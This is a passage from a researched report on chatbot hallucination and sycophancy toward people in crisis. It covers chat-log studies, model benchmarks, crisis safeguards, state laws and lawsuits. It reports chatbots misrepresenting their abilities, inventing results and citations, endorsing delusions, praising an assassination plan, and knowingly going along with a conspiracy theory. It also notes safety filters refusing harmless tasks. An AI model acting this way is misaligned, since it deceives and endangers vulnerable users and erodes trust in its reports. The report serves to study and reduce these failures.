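Doubt can make the problem worse. A sensible person who suspects flattery asks for proof, and if the chatbot can't run a test or find a source, its most likely response may be to make up a successful test or a plausible reference. Naboulsi's finding that requests for citations increased fabrication is consistent with this. The user then has an apparent answer to the doubt that might have protected them. Invented calculations are especially hard to catch because checking them takes more expertise than dialling a phone number to see if it works.

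### How often the logs contain each fault

Moore and colleagues used a language model to apply 28 codes to 391,562 messages in 19 users' 4,761 chatbot conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Averaged across users, 65% of the chatbots' messages offered affirmation or encouragement, 36.7% misrepresented what the chatbot could do, and 29.4% endorsed a delusion.

The figure for misrepresented abilities is the least reliable. When human raters checked a sample, they agreed with the model on only 5 of the 14 messages it had flagged. If the same proportion held throughout, the true rate would be about 13%, though 14 messages are too few to correct the figure reliably. The code is also broad, covering both false claims of access or action and a chatbot's claim to feel the user's feet on the ground. The figure for affirmation is more reliable, since raters agreed on 15 of the 18 flagged messages,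 but it includes harmless reassurance as well as praise for delusions.

None of the 28 codes covers ordinary factual errors such as a fake reference or a wrong calculation, so the study can't show how much of the invented evidence came with each kind of praise. All the users had reported harm, many through a support group, and there was no comparison group, so chatbots may have been just as affirming in conversations that did no damage. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, but users who were already absorbed may have elicited more of these messages.

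In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used these logs to test other models. They selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, each up to 20 messages long, and had each model write its own reply to every user message. After each reply the test returned to the original transcript, so a model's earlier replies never affected its later ones. Another language model scored the replies.

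| Source of the replies | Misrepresented its abilities | Endorsed a delusion | Offered affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.0% | 85.4% | 97.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66.3% | 62.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 36.7% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 32.1% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.1% | 1.2% | 61.7% |

The original rates are high because the researchers chose passages that showed each behaviour, so they aren't estimates for ordinary use. Each column also draws on a different set of passages. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about 1% of its replies, compared with 37% for GPT-4o, yet it still offered affirmation in 62%. A model can evidently remain encouraging while making far fewer false claims.

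GPT-4o did much better in the test than in the original conversations, many of which it had produced. Part of the gap arises because the passages were chosen for their bad replies, and a second try at such passages will usually look better. The test also left out the memories and hidden instructions that the original chatbot may have had, so it may understate how badly chatbots behave in deployed products, where memory can bring back old falsehoods.

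Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. After allowing for how often the chatbot's earlier messages had shown the same fault, the researchers estimated that an extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour, a category that includes misrepresented abilities, by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. If that result holds for other models, a test of sycophancy alone could miss much of the deterioration in a long chat. However, the result comes from one model and from transcripts in which a different chatbot had already responded badly.

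### Delusions that belong to two parties

After a long spiral, it may be hard to tell whether a false belief came from the user or the chatbot. Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that some false beliefs belong to both. She draws on distributed cognition, the view that thinking can take place partly in the tools and people we rely on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. On one version of this view, the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

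Osler replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot that stores his past conversations. Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and its list includes the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist. Otto now seems to remember the museum and searches Manhattan for it. The chatbot introduced the error, but Osler attributes the hallucination to the whole process of remembering, which includes Otto and the chatbot.

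Osler's main example is a real case that began with the user's own claims. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his companion on the app Replika, that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and told him that he was well trained. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. After his arrest, an assessment found that he was suffering from psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason. Osler argues that Sarai was both a tool for working out the plan and something like another person, whose approval made Chail's private fantasy feel shared.

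Sarai, the chatbot in the Chail case, told Chail that he was well trained and that his plan would work, but it had no grounds for either claim. It presented these false or baseless statements as fact, prompted by Chail's own account of himself. Under this report's definitions, they were hallucinations that sycophancy helped to cause, although Osler presents the case as one that doesn't depend on the chatbot introducing errors.

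If Osler is right, asking whether the user or the chatbot "had" the delusion may have no single answer, but the causes may still be separable. Her two examples differ in who introduced the error, and it is often possible to tell from a complete log who introduced each false claim, even when the user and chatbot developed the final belief together. Her account is, however, a reason to avoid a single verdict on a whole conversation. One of the users in the chat-log study began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. At the start, the chatbot had not presented anything false as fact and the user had no false belief for it to validate. The log might show both changing gradually, with no obvious first error.

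A critic could say more simply that an unreliable tool gave Otto a false belief. That description fits the same facts without requiring a disputed theory of the mind. Osler's version still helps explain why a lasting correction has to change both Otto's belief and the chatbot's memory. If Otto learns that the museum doesn't exist but it stays in the chatbot's memory, he may get the same recommendation next month. If someone deletes the chatbot's memory but Otto still believes the museum exists, he may mention it again and the chatbot may store it again.

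## Training and grounding models to make fewer false statements

Developers have four main ways to reduce a model's false statements. They can train it to say "I don't know", give it a source to answer from, check its answers for signs of guessing, or train it to state its uncertainty. Any of these might have kept the woman from being given a dead helpline number, but each can also remove or weaken a correct answer.

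### Rewarding "I don't know"

Abstention training teaches a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. In one method, the developer asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, perhaps twenty times each. The developer then trains the model to give the correct answer to questions it nearly always got right, and to say "I don't know" to those it mostly got wrong. Another method uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and deducts points for wrong answers, as in the scoring rule described earlier.

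Somebody has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in 41 subject areas. One common measure on it is a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for abstaining. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

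A net score can't show that kind of change, because each extra right answer cancels an extra wrong one. The two invented models in this table would both score 0.57.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong answers | 13% | 3% |
| "I don't know" | 17% | 37% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | −0.47 | 0.33 |
| How often it guesses when it doesn't know | 43% | 8% |

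Model A would be better for a quiz, but Model B is much safer for giving a phone number that someone may try only once. A developer who trained towards the net score would still have no reason to prefer Model B.

Abstention training also depends on how well the model's internal signals separate what it knows from what it doesn't. These signals are imperfect, so a more cautious model also withholds correct answers, as Yona and colleagues found. Another weakness is that the training questions tend to be short and have one clear answer, whereas a request for a helpline may come at the end of a long, frightened message. Caution learned on trivia may not carry over to such requests.

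A model that abstains more can also omit more useful information. "I don't know" is a poor reply to someone who might hurt themselves tonight. A better reply would admit that the chatbot has no reliable number for the helpline, but still tell the person to ring the emergency services if they are in danger. A grader that checks only whether the number is right would score both replies the same, so training with it wouldn't teach the model to prefer the better one.

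### What current hallucination rates measure

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. These rates measure how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly, as in the last row of the table above, not the share of all its answers that are false. If a model answered 70% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest, about 18% of its replies would be false.

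OpenAI's models seem to guess less than they did in the spring. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by the newsletter writer karozieminski, gives rates on the same benchmark of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, though the benchmark may have changed since then. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for Google's newer model. A fall from 50% to 4.2% in about half a year is large enough to suggest that the two numbers may not measure the same thing, so it would be rash to conclude that Gemini guesses far less often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

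Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark for factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis, but that ranking doesn't measure how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. If a model knows more, fewer people will ask it a question it can't answer, but those who do are no safer. Even a very knowledgeable model may not know the phone number of a small local clinic, for example.

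AA-Omniscience also tests models without web search, which many chatbots now have. Its rates are for models answering from memory and can't be assumed to hold for finished products, let alone for conversations with people in crisis.

### Answering from a source

Grounding a model means having it answer from text it is given rather than from what it memorized in training. Usually, software turns the user's message into a search query, finds matching pages or database entries, and adds their text to the prompt. Grounding suits the rare facts on which models guess most. A model has difficulty recalling a phone number that appeared on only one page of its training data, but it can easily copy the number from the prompt.

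Each step can fail. Suppose the search finds the right organisation 97% of the time, the page is up to date 98% of the time, and the model copies the number correctly 99% of the time. Users then get a working number about 94% of the time. In the other 6% of cases, they may see a wrong number with a link beside it, which makes it look checked. A search can easily return a page for another country, or an old number that hundreds of directories still list. During the Pacific tsunami, a correct page could become wrong within an hour.

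The model can also misreport a good source, as Google's AI summaries sometimes do. Anthropic tracks a related fault, input hallucination, in which a model misrepresents a file, a search result or something the user said earlier. In about 4,100 automated test scenarios, Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous Claude models. That is encouraging for grounding, because a retrieved page is one of those inputs. But the same model gave more wrong answers from memory, so a model can evidently get better at reporting sources while guessing more when it has none.

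A model can cite real sources that don't bear on the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which the newest Mythos model cited literature with "only shallow contextual relevance". Specialists noticed the problem, but a frightened patient who sees a link to a medical journal probably wouldn't.

Restricting the search to verified sources, such as a national health service or a helpline directory, excludes many bad pages. It also leaves more questions without a match, and the model then has to decline to answer or rely on what it learned in training. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for helplines, since the list is short and somebody can maintain it. The approach is much harder to apply to medical advice, where the right page depends on facts about the patient that the user may not have mentioned.

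### Why an average is not enough

Even a very accurate model can be unreliable in ways that its average score doesn't show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a rule about letters. The tasks come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every task six times. From these results, the researchers estimated how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 attempts, four at each variant.

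The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 attempts had to be right. The table gives the results for the leading model from each of three companies' flagship lines. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right in all 16 attempts | After one failure, chance that three more tries also fail |
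|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | about 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | about 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | about 71% |

A person in crisis who asks once faces the single-try error rate, not the 14% shortfall, but the stricter measure shows how the errors are distributed. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 attempts in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular tasks. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed every time, and the rest from tasks it sometimes got right.

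Clustered errors would be unfair as well as dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a chatbot gives 97% of its users the right helpline number, and the other 3% all live in one small country whose number it has wrong. Its average accuracy is high, but everyone in that country who asks gets a number that doesn't work, even if they ask again. Unstable errors, like those of Amazon's Rufus, are more of a problem for testers, who can easily miss them.

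Small changes in wording matter too. Among the 12 best models, failures within a family were usually confined to one of its four variants. A company that tests "What number do I call if I'm suicidal?" therefore can't assume the model will do as well with "who do i ring, i cant do this anymore".

These figures can't be used to estimate error rates in a crisis. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers chose tasks on which some model had already failed. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 attempts right between 83% and 97% of the time. The scores also count refusals as failures. Only Anthropic's models had refusals, because the company's safety filters blocked 0.6% of Fable 5.2's attempts and 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's, all on harmless tasks.

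### Detecting likely guesses

Hallucination detection checks a model's answers before the user reads them, without changing the model. One method asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. It would have caught the three different dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for one person's birthday. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation required and may delay the reply.

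Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. The last column of the table above suggests that this limitation grows as models improve. When GPT-6.2 Astra got a task wrong, there was about a 95% chance that it would also get it wrong on all three further tries. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model tested, the chance was about 52%. A model can be wrong in a different way each time, so sampling might still expose some of Astra's errors. But better models seem to make fewer random errors, and the errors that remain are more often ones they repeat. Giving an outdated helpline number would probably be a repeated error.

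Another method is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal activity. This adds little delay because the model has to run only once. The work on "hallucination neurons" showed that such detectors can fail in a new subject area. A company that trained its probe on trivia would therefore have to check that it works on messages from people in distress.

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of answers are false, and that the detector catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 16 false ones and 98 correct ones, so about 86% of the flagged answers are correct. Withholding every flagged answer would remove most of the false ones, but also about one in ten of the correct ones. Using the flag to trigger a lookup makes more sense, because it combines detection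 with grounding and delays the user only briefly.

### Putting uncertainty into words

A model may have a usable signal of doubt and still write in a confident tone. Training can try to bring the two together by asking the model to state a confidence, c, with each answer and penalising it by the squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

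p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

and this is smallest when c equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. Bluffing therefore costs more than honesty. Developers can then train the model to translate the number into ordinary phrases such as "I'm fairly sure".

Current models still make most of their errors without expressing doubt. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 examine the failed tasks, it found expressions of doubt in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, found doubt in fewer tasks but ranked the companies in the same order. The study did not check correct answers for doubt, so Anthropic's models may hedge just as often when they are right. In that case, their hedging would not help readers spot errors. Anthropic's *System Card*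 (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated answers it was unsure of.

In an emergency, a model can do harm by hedging its advice as well as its factual claims. People in the trivia experiment described earlier almost never relied on an answer that opened with an expression of doubt. If users treated "maybe you should call an ambulance" the same way, an honest expression of doubt could lead to a death.

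A model can be unsure of a diagnosis and still be sure what the user should do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a man's chest pain is a heart attack, and that staying at home with one is a hundred times worse than calling an ambulance for nothing. The expected harm of staying at home is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for calling. The model should tell him that it can't know what is causing the pain and that he should call an ambulance now. Training that rewards a cautious tone in the whole reply could easily make the instruction tentative too, so graders need to score the confidence of the explanation and the firmness of the instruction separately.

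### What happens to sycophancy

None of the four methods targets sycophancy directly, and some can miss it completely. If the man says his tablets are poison and the chatbot answers five times, all five answers are subject to the same pressure to agree with him, so they may be perfectly consistent. A detector would work better if one of the five answers were to a neutral version of his question. Grounding can fail in a similar way, because a search for "why these tablets are poison" will mostly find pages by people who think so. The chatbot can then quote those pages accurately and still mislead him, much like the facts-only chatbot in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. And if a model detects an error but agrees anyway, as Pandey concluded of the models he tested, it has no uncertainty to express.

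Grounding and abstention should still make sycophancy less dangerous by limiting what a chatbot can invent to support a user's belief. That would have mattered in the case of Allan Brooks, whose chatbot gave him made-up results as well as praise.

Tests that measure both hallucination and sycophancy in the same model give mixed results. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that both had improved markedly since Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5. It also did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. When hidden instructions told it to promote a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, it often labelled the claim in its reasoning as false but harmless enough to go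 along with.

These comparisons are between whole models that differ in many ways, so they can't show which part of the training caused which change. But a developer who measures only one fault can't assume the other has changed in the same way. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less warm than Mythos 5 and more prone to a discouraging or moralising tone. Less flattery is welcome, but a person in distress who feels lectured may close the chat before reaching the phone number.

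A model can guess often and still rarely endorse a user's delusions. GPT-5.5 had the 86% guessing rate that karozieminski reports, but it rarely endorsed delusions in a test of six chatbots. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,200 simulated conversations between these chatbots and users whose distress grew worse, with each scenario run with and without a delusional belief. When the user had such a belief, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed it in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models.

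The vulnerable models detected distress about as often with or without a delusion present, but when there was one, they directed the user to help up to 4.5 times less often. Aquilina and colleagues tried several fixes that required no retraining. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce its endorsement of delusions. Asking it to assess whether the user was deluded, and giving it guidance on how to respond, reduced endorsement significantly.

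That fix depends on the model recognising a delusion, which the most vulnerable models did unreliably. It also restored only some of the missing safety advice, so a chatbot that stopped agreeing with a deluded user could still fail to tell them where to get help. The study scored validation and safety advice, not factual accuracy, so a model that passed might still give that user a phone number that doesn't work.

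## Product safeguards, law and liability

A company can also protect users without retraining its model, by adding software that shows a helpline number a person has checked, whatever the model writes. Lawmakers have begun to require some of these safeguards, and courts are considering who is responsible when a chatbot does harm.

### What happens to a message from someone in distress

Suppose the woman who wanted a helpline number sends her message to a current chatbot. As the model receives it, a separate program called a classifier scans it for signs of danger. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes one such classifier, a small AI model that looks for possible suicidal thoughts, real or fictional, in active conversations. Products respond to a warning in different ways, and only some of the possible responses replace generated text with checked text.

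| Step | What changes | Has anyone checked the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A different model writes the reply | No |
| Safety summary | The model receives a note about earlier conversations | No, another model writes the note |
| Helpline panel | Phone numbers and links appear on the screen | Yes |
| Alert to a chosen contact | A friend or relative gets a message | A person reviews the case before the message goes out |

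In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). These models work through a problem before they reply and, according to the company, apply safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that routing works message by message and is temporary. So the woman's next message could go back to the default model. Like the default model, a reasoning model generates its text, so it can still invent a phone number.

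The helpline panel avoids that problem. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the detection system, not Claude, produces Claude's banner. The banner lists helplines for the user's location from a directory covering more than 170 countries, which the crisis support organisation ThroughLine verifies and maintains. ChatGPT also shows local helplines. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel in Google's Gemini that lets the user call, text or chat with a helpline at one touch and stays available for the rest of the conversation. Claude's banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after the user has seen it, so someone who dismisses it and then gets worse may have only the model's reply to rely on.

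A panel showing a helpline number doesn't stop the model from writing another number in its reply. If the two numbers differ, the user has to guess which is right. A developer could prevent this by having software replace any helpline number in the reply with the one in the directory.

The software should act more readily when a false alarm would do less harm. If p is the chance that the user is in danger, acting is worthwhile when p is greater than f/(f + m), where f is the harm done by a false alarm and m is the harm done by missing a real crisis. Suppose that missing a crisis is 100 times as bad as showing an unneeded banner, and that alerting a relative needlessly is 10 times as bad as showing one. The banner should then appear when p is above about 1%, and the relative should be alerted when p is above about 9%. Anthropic reasons in the same way about its banner, saying on its help page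 that it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone.

### How well the safeguards work

None of this helps if the classifier misses the crisis. The banner in ChatGPT Health never appeared in 10 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's post gives scores for the replies of its late-2025 models, which newer models have since replaced, but no miss rate for its classifier.

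| Test of replies about suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single, clearly risky message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation, continued partway through | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The percentages are the share of replies that were appropriate. Scores were lower in longer conversations, but those tests also contained harder situations, so length alone may not explain the difference. Anthropic ran the tests without the product's usual instructions to the model.

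The same models did much worse at correcting course in old conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 16.5%. Anthropic hadn't chosen the conversations because they had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. The company attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Haiku 4.5, which it had trained to push back more, reached 37%, though testers sometimes found its pushback excessive.

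OpenAI's results also depend heavily on the choice of conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that an update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm where the risk emerged gradually. The earlier version therefore responded safely in at most two thirds of those cases, whether the 50% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Clinicians who rated replies for the October report agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so any such score depends partly on whose judgement the company adopts.

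The May 2026 update also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger for use in later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make ChatGPT treat a safe user as dangerous or overlook a real warning. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the notes for a limited time and using them only for serious concerns.

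### Whether people reach a human

In their accounts of their helpline panels, the companies don't report how many people who see a panel go on to call. Anthropic doesn't send conversations to helplines, so its panel isn't a handoff by this report's definition. Not sending them protects privacy, but it means a caller has to explain everything again.

Repeated referrals may achieve little if the rest of the conversation is harmful. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. According to AI Standard of Care, part of the company's defence is that ChatGPT advised him more than 100 times to consult crisis resources.

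OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative to be alerted in a crisis. The contact has a week to accept. If the detection system later finds signs of serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, which says that self-harm came up but includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour. An hour would be too long in an emergency like the last 17 minutes of Zane Shamblin's conversation, but a review begun during the preceding four hours might have finished in time.

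The feature helps only people who know about it and have set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app. It agreed that the feature was its own after her colleague insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, so the first answer was partly right about that mode, but it was wrong to suggest that the feature belonged to another app. The company reported "good adoption" without giving numbers.

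The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to nominate anyone. Members of support groups run by another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, had asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly.

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Axios, *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides*, 2025). Excluded teenagers no longer get false answers or validation from these chats, but they also lose any support the chats gave them, and some may move to a less careful service.

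### Disclaimers

Companies also warn users in general terms. In its published suicide protocol, for example, Anthropic states that Claude is "not a substitute for professional mental health care". Such notices usually appear in the terms of use or in small print on the screen. Models now add them to medical answers much less often than they used to. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) asked successive generations of models the same medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, it fell from about 20% in 2023 to about 1%.

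That decline might matter less than it seems, because a notice on every answer can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. It may lower trust in all of them. In a 2024 study by Moritz Reis and colleagues, people rated identical medical advice as less reliable if a label attributed it to AI. Lower trust protects people from false reassurance, but it could also make them ignore correct advice to call an ambulance. The study measured ratings of written advice, so it doesn't show what people in a crisis would do.

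A reminder that the chatbot is software addresses only the mistaken belief that it is a person. It might have stopped Thongbue Wongbandue from setting out to meet the chatbot "Big sis Billie", but it would not have helped Allan Brooks, who knew he was talking to an AI and still believed its mathematics.

### What the law requires

California's main law on the subject is SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition because it can remember past conversations, though a company could dispute that.

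SB 243 bars a chatbot from talking to users unless the operator has a protocol to keep it from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law doesn't specify who must check that the phone number in a referral works. A court might decide that giving a dead number isn't a referral, but the wording leaves this open to dispute. From July 2027, operators must report how many referrals they issued in the previous year, but not how many people used them.

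AB 489, the California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), took effect on the same day and prohibits AI systems from using terms that imply a licensed human is providing their advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the professional licensing boards can seek court orders to stop it. The law would apply to a "therapist" character that invents a licence number, but not to a chatbot that gives someone a false diagnosis without claiming to be a doctor.

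MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. All twelve laws require some response to suicidal users, but several have yet to take effect. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee has banned AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026. Illinois had already gone further in August 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering therapy through AI alone.

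California's next law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, protects children and is one of the few to mention flattery. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict, requiring the operator, when a threat is credible and imminent, either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

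The table shows which faults the main provisions address.

| Law | In force from | False statements | Validation | Missing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Must disclose that it is AI if users could be misled | Must have a protocol against suicide content | Must refer suicidal users to a crisis service |
| California AB 489 | January 2026 | No implied human licence | – | – |
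| Tennessee SB 1580 | July 2026 | No posing as a licensed mental health professional | – | – |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Must disclose that it is AI | – | Must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users |
| California SB 1119 (children) | Mostly July 2027 | No claims to be human or sentient | No disproportionate praise or flattery | Must connect the child to a crisis line or alert a parent |

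The rules on false statements mostly concern what the chatbot is, rather than what it tells people about their health. SB 1119 comes closest to covering medical errors. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. None of the provisions in the table prohibits giving an adult a false medical answer. European data protection law has an accuracy rule, which noyb invoked for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but it applies only to personal data, so it wouldn't cover a helpline number that is out of service.

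SB 1119 should also make the causes of harm easier to investigate. If an operator knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The provision doesn't require the operator to keep the model, which investigators would also need to test the cause properly.

### Suing over a false answer

Someone harmed by a false answer can sue for negligent misrepresentation. They generally have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something false, and that they suffered harm by reasonably relying on it. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and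 claim the discount afterwards.

Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on its website and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, and it awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision did not depend on whether the chatbot's answer was sycophantic.

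A lawsuit over a wrong helpline number or diagnosis would be harder to win than the Air Canada case. Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer, so its duty was clear and it knew the right answer. The Canadian decision also doesn't bind American courts, which have often protected publishers of false information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts. An AI company is in a weaker position than that publisher because the false statement came from its own system rather than an outside author.

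A plaintiff can also argue that the chatbot practised medicine without a licence. The argument suits cases like those of Scott Winters and Sam Nelson, who allegedly received personal medical or drug advice. But legislatures wrote licensing laws for human practitioners. The lack of a licence also doesn't prove that the advice was wrong, since the chatbot would still have been unlicensed if it had correctly told Winters he might have a blood clot.

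### Suing over agreement

Sycophancy fits better than hallucination under product liability, the law on harm from defective products. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify it. Sycophancy appears across thousands of replies and results partly from training choices, so lawyers can present it as a design more easily than a single wrong number, which looks more like an accident.

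A false answer can support a claim of defective design. The plaintiff would argue that the company let its model generate phone numbers when it could have used a verified directory. That argument gets stronger as more companies adopt such directories, because their products show that a safer design is practical.

The most important American ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. AWKO Law's *Parent's Guide* overstates the ruling when it says the judge found a chatbot's output to be a product and not speech. By the judge's reasoning, a complaint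 about how a company built a chatbot to keep users attached is stronger than a complaint about one false sentence.

No appeal court reviewed that reasoning. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with a suit over the death of a 13-year-old in Colorado, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). The terms are secret.

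The coordinated proceeding in California, which includes the Shamblin and Enneking suits, could settle more. It puts similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge, who can rule on shared questions such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT's design was defective or caused any of the deaths.

### The companies' defences

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case about a pure hallucination, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. The journalist doubted the claim and soon established that it was false, so nobody acted on it. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to a case in which a frightened person believed the answer and had no time to check it.

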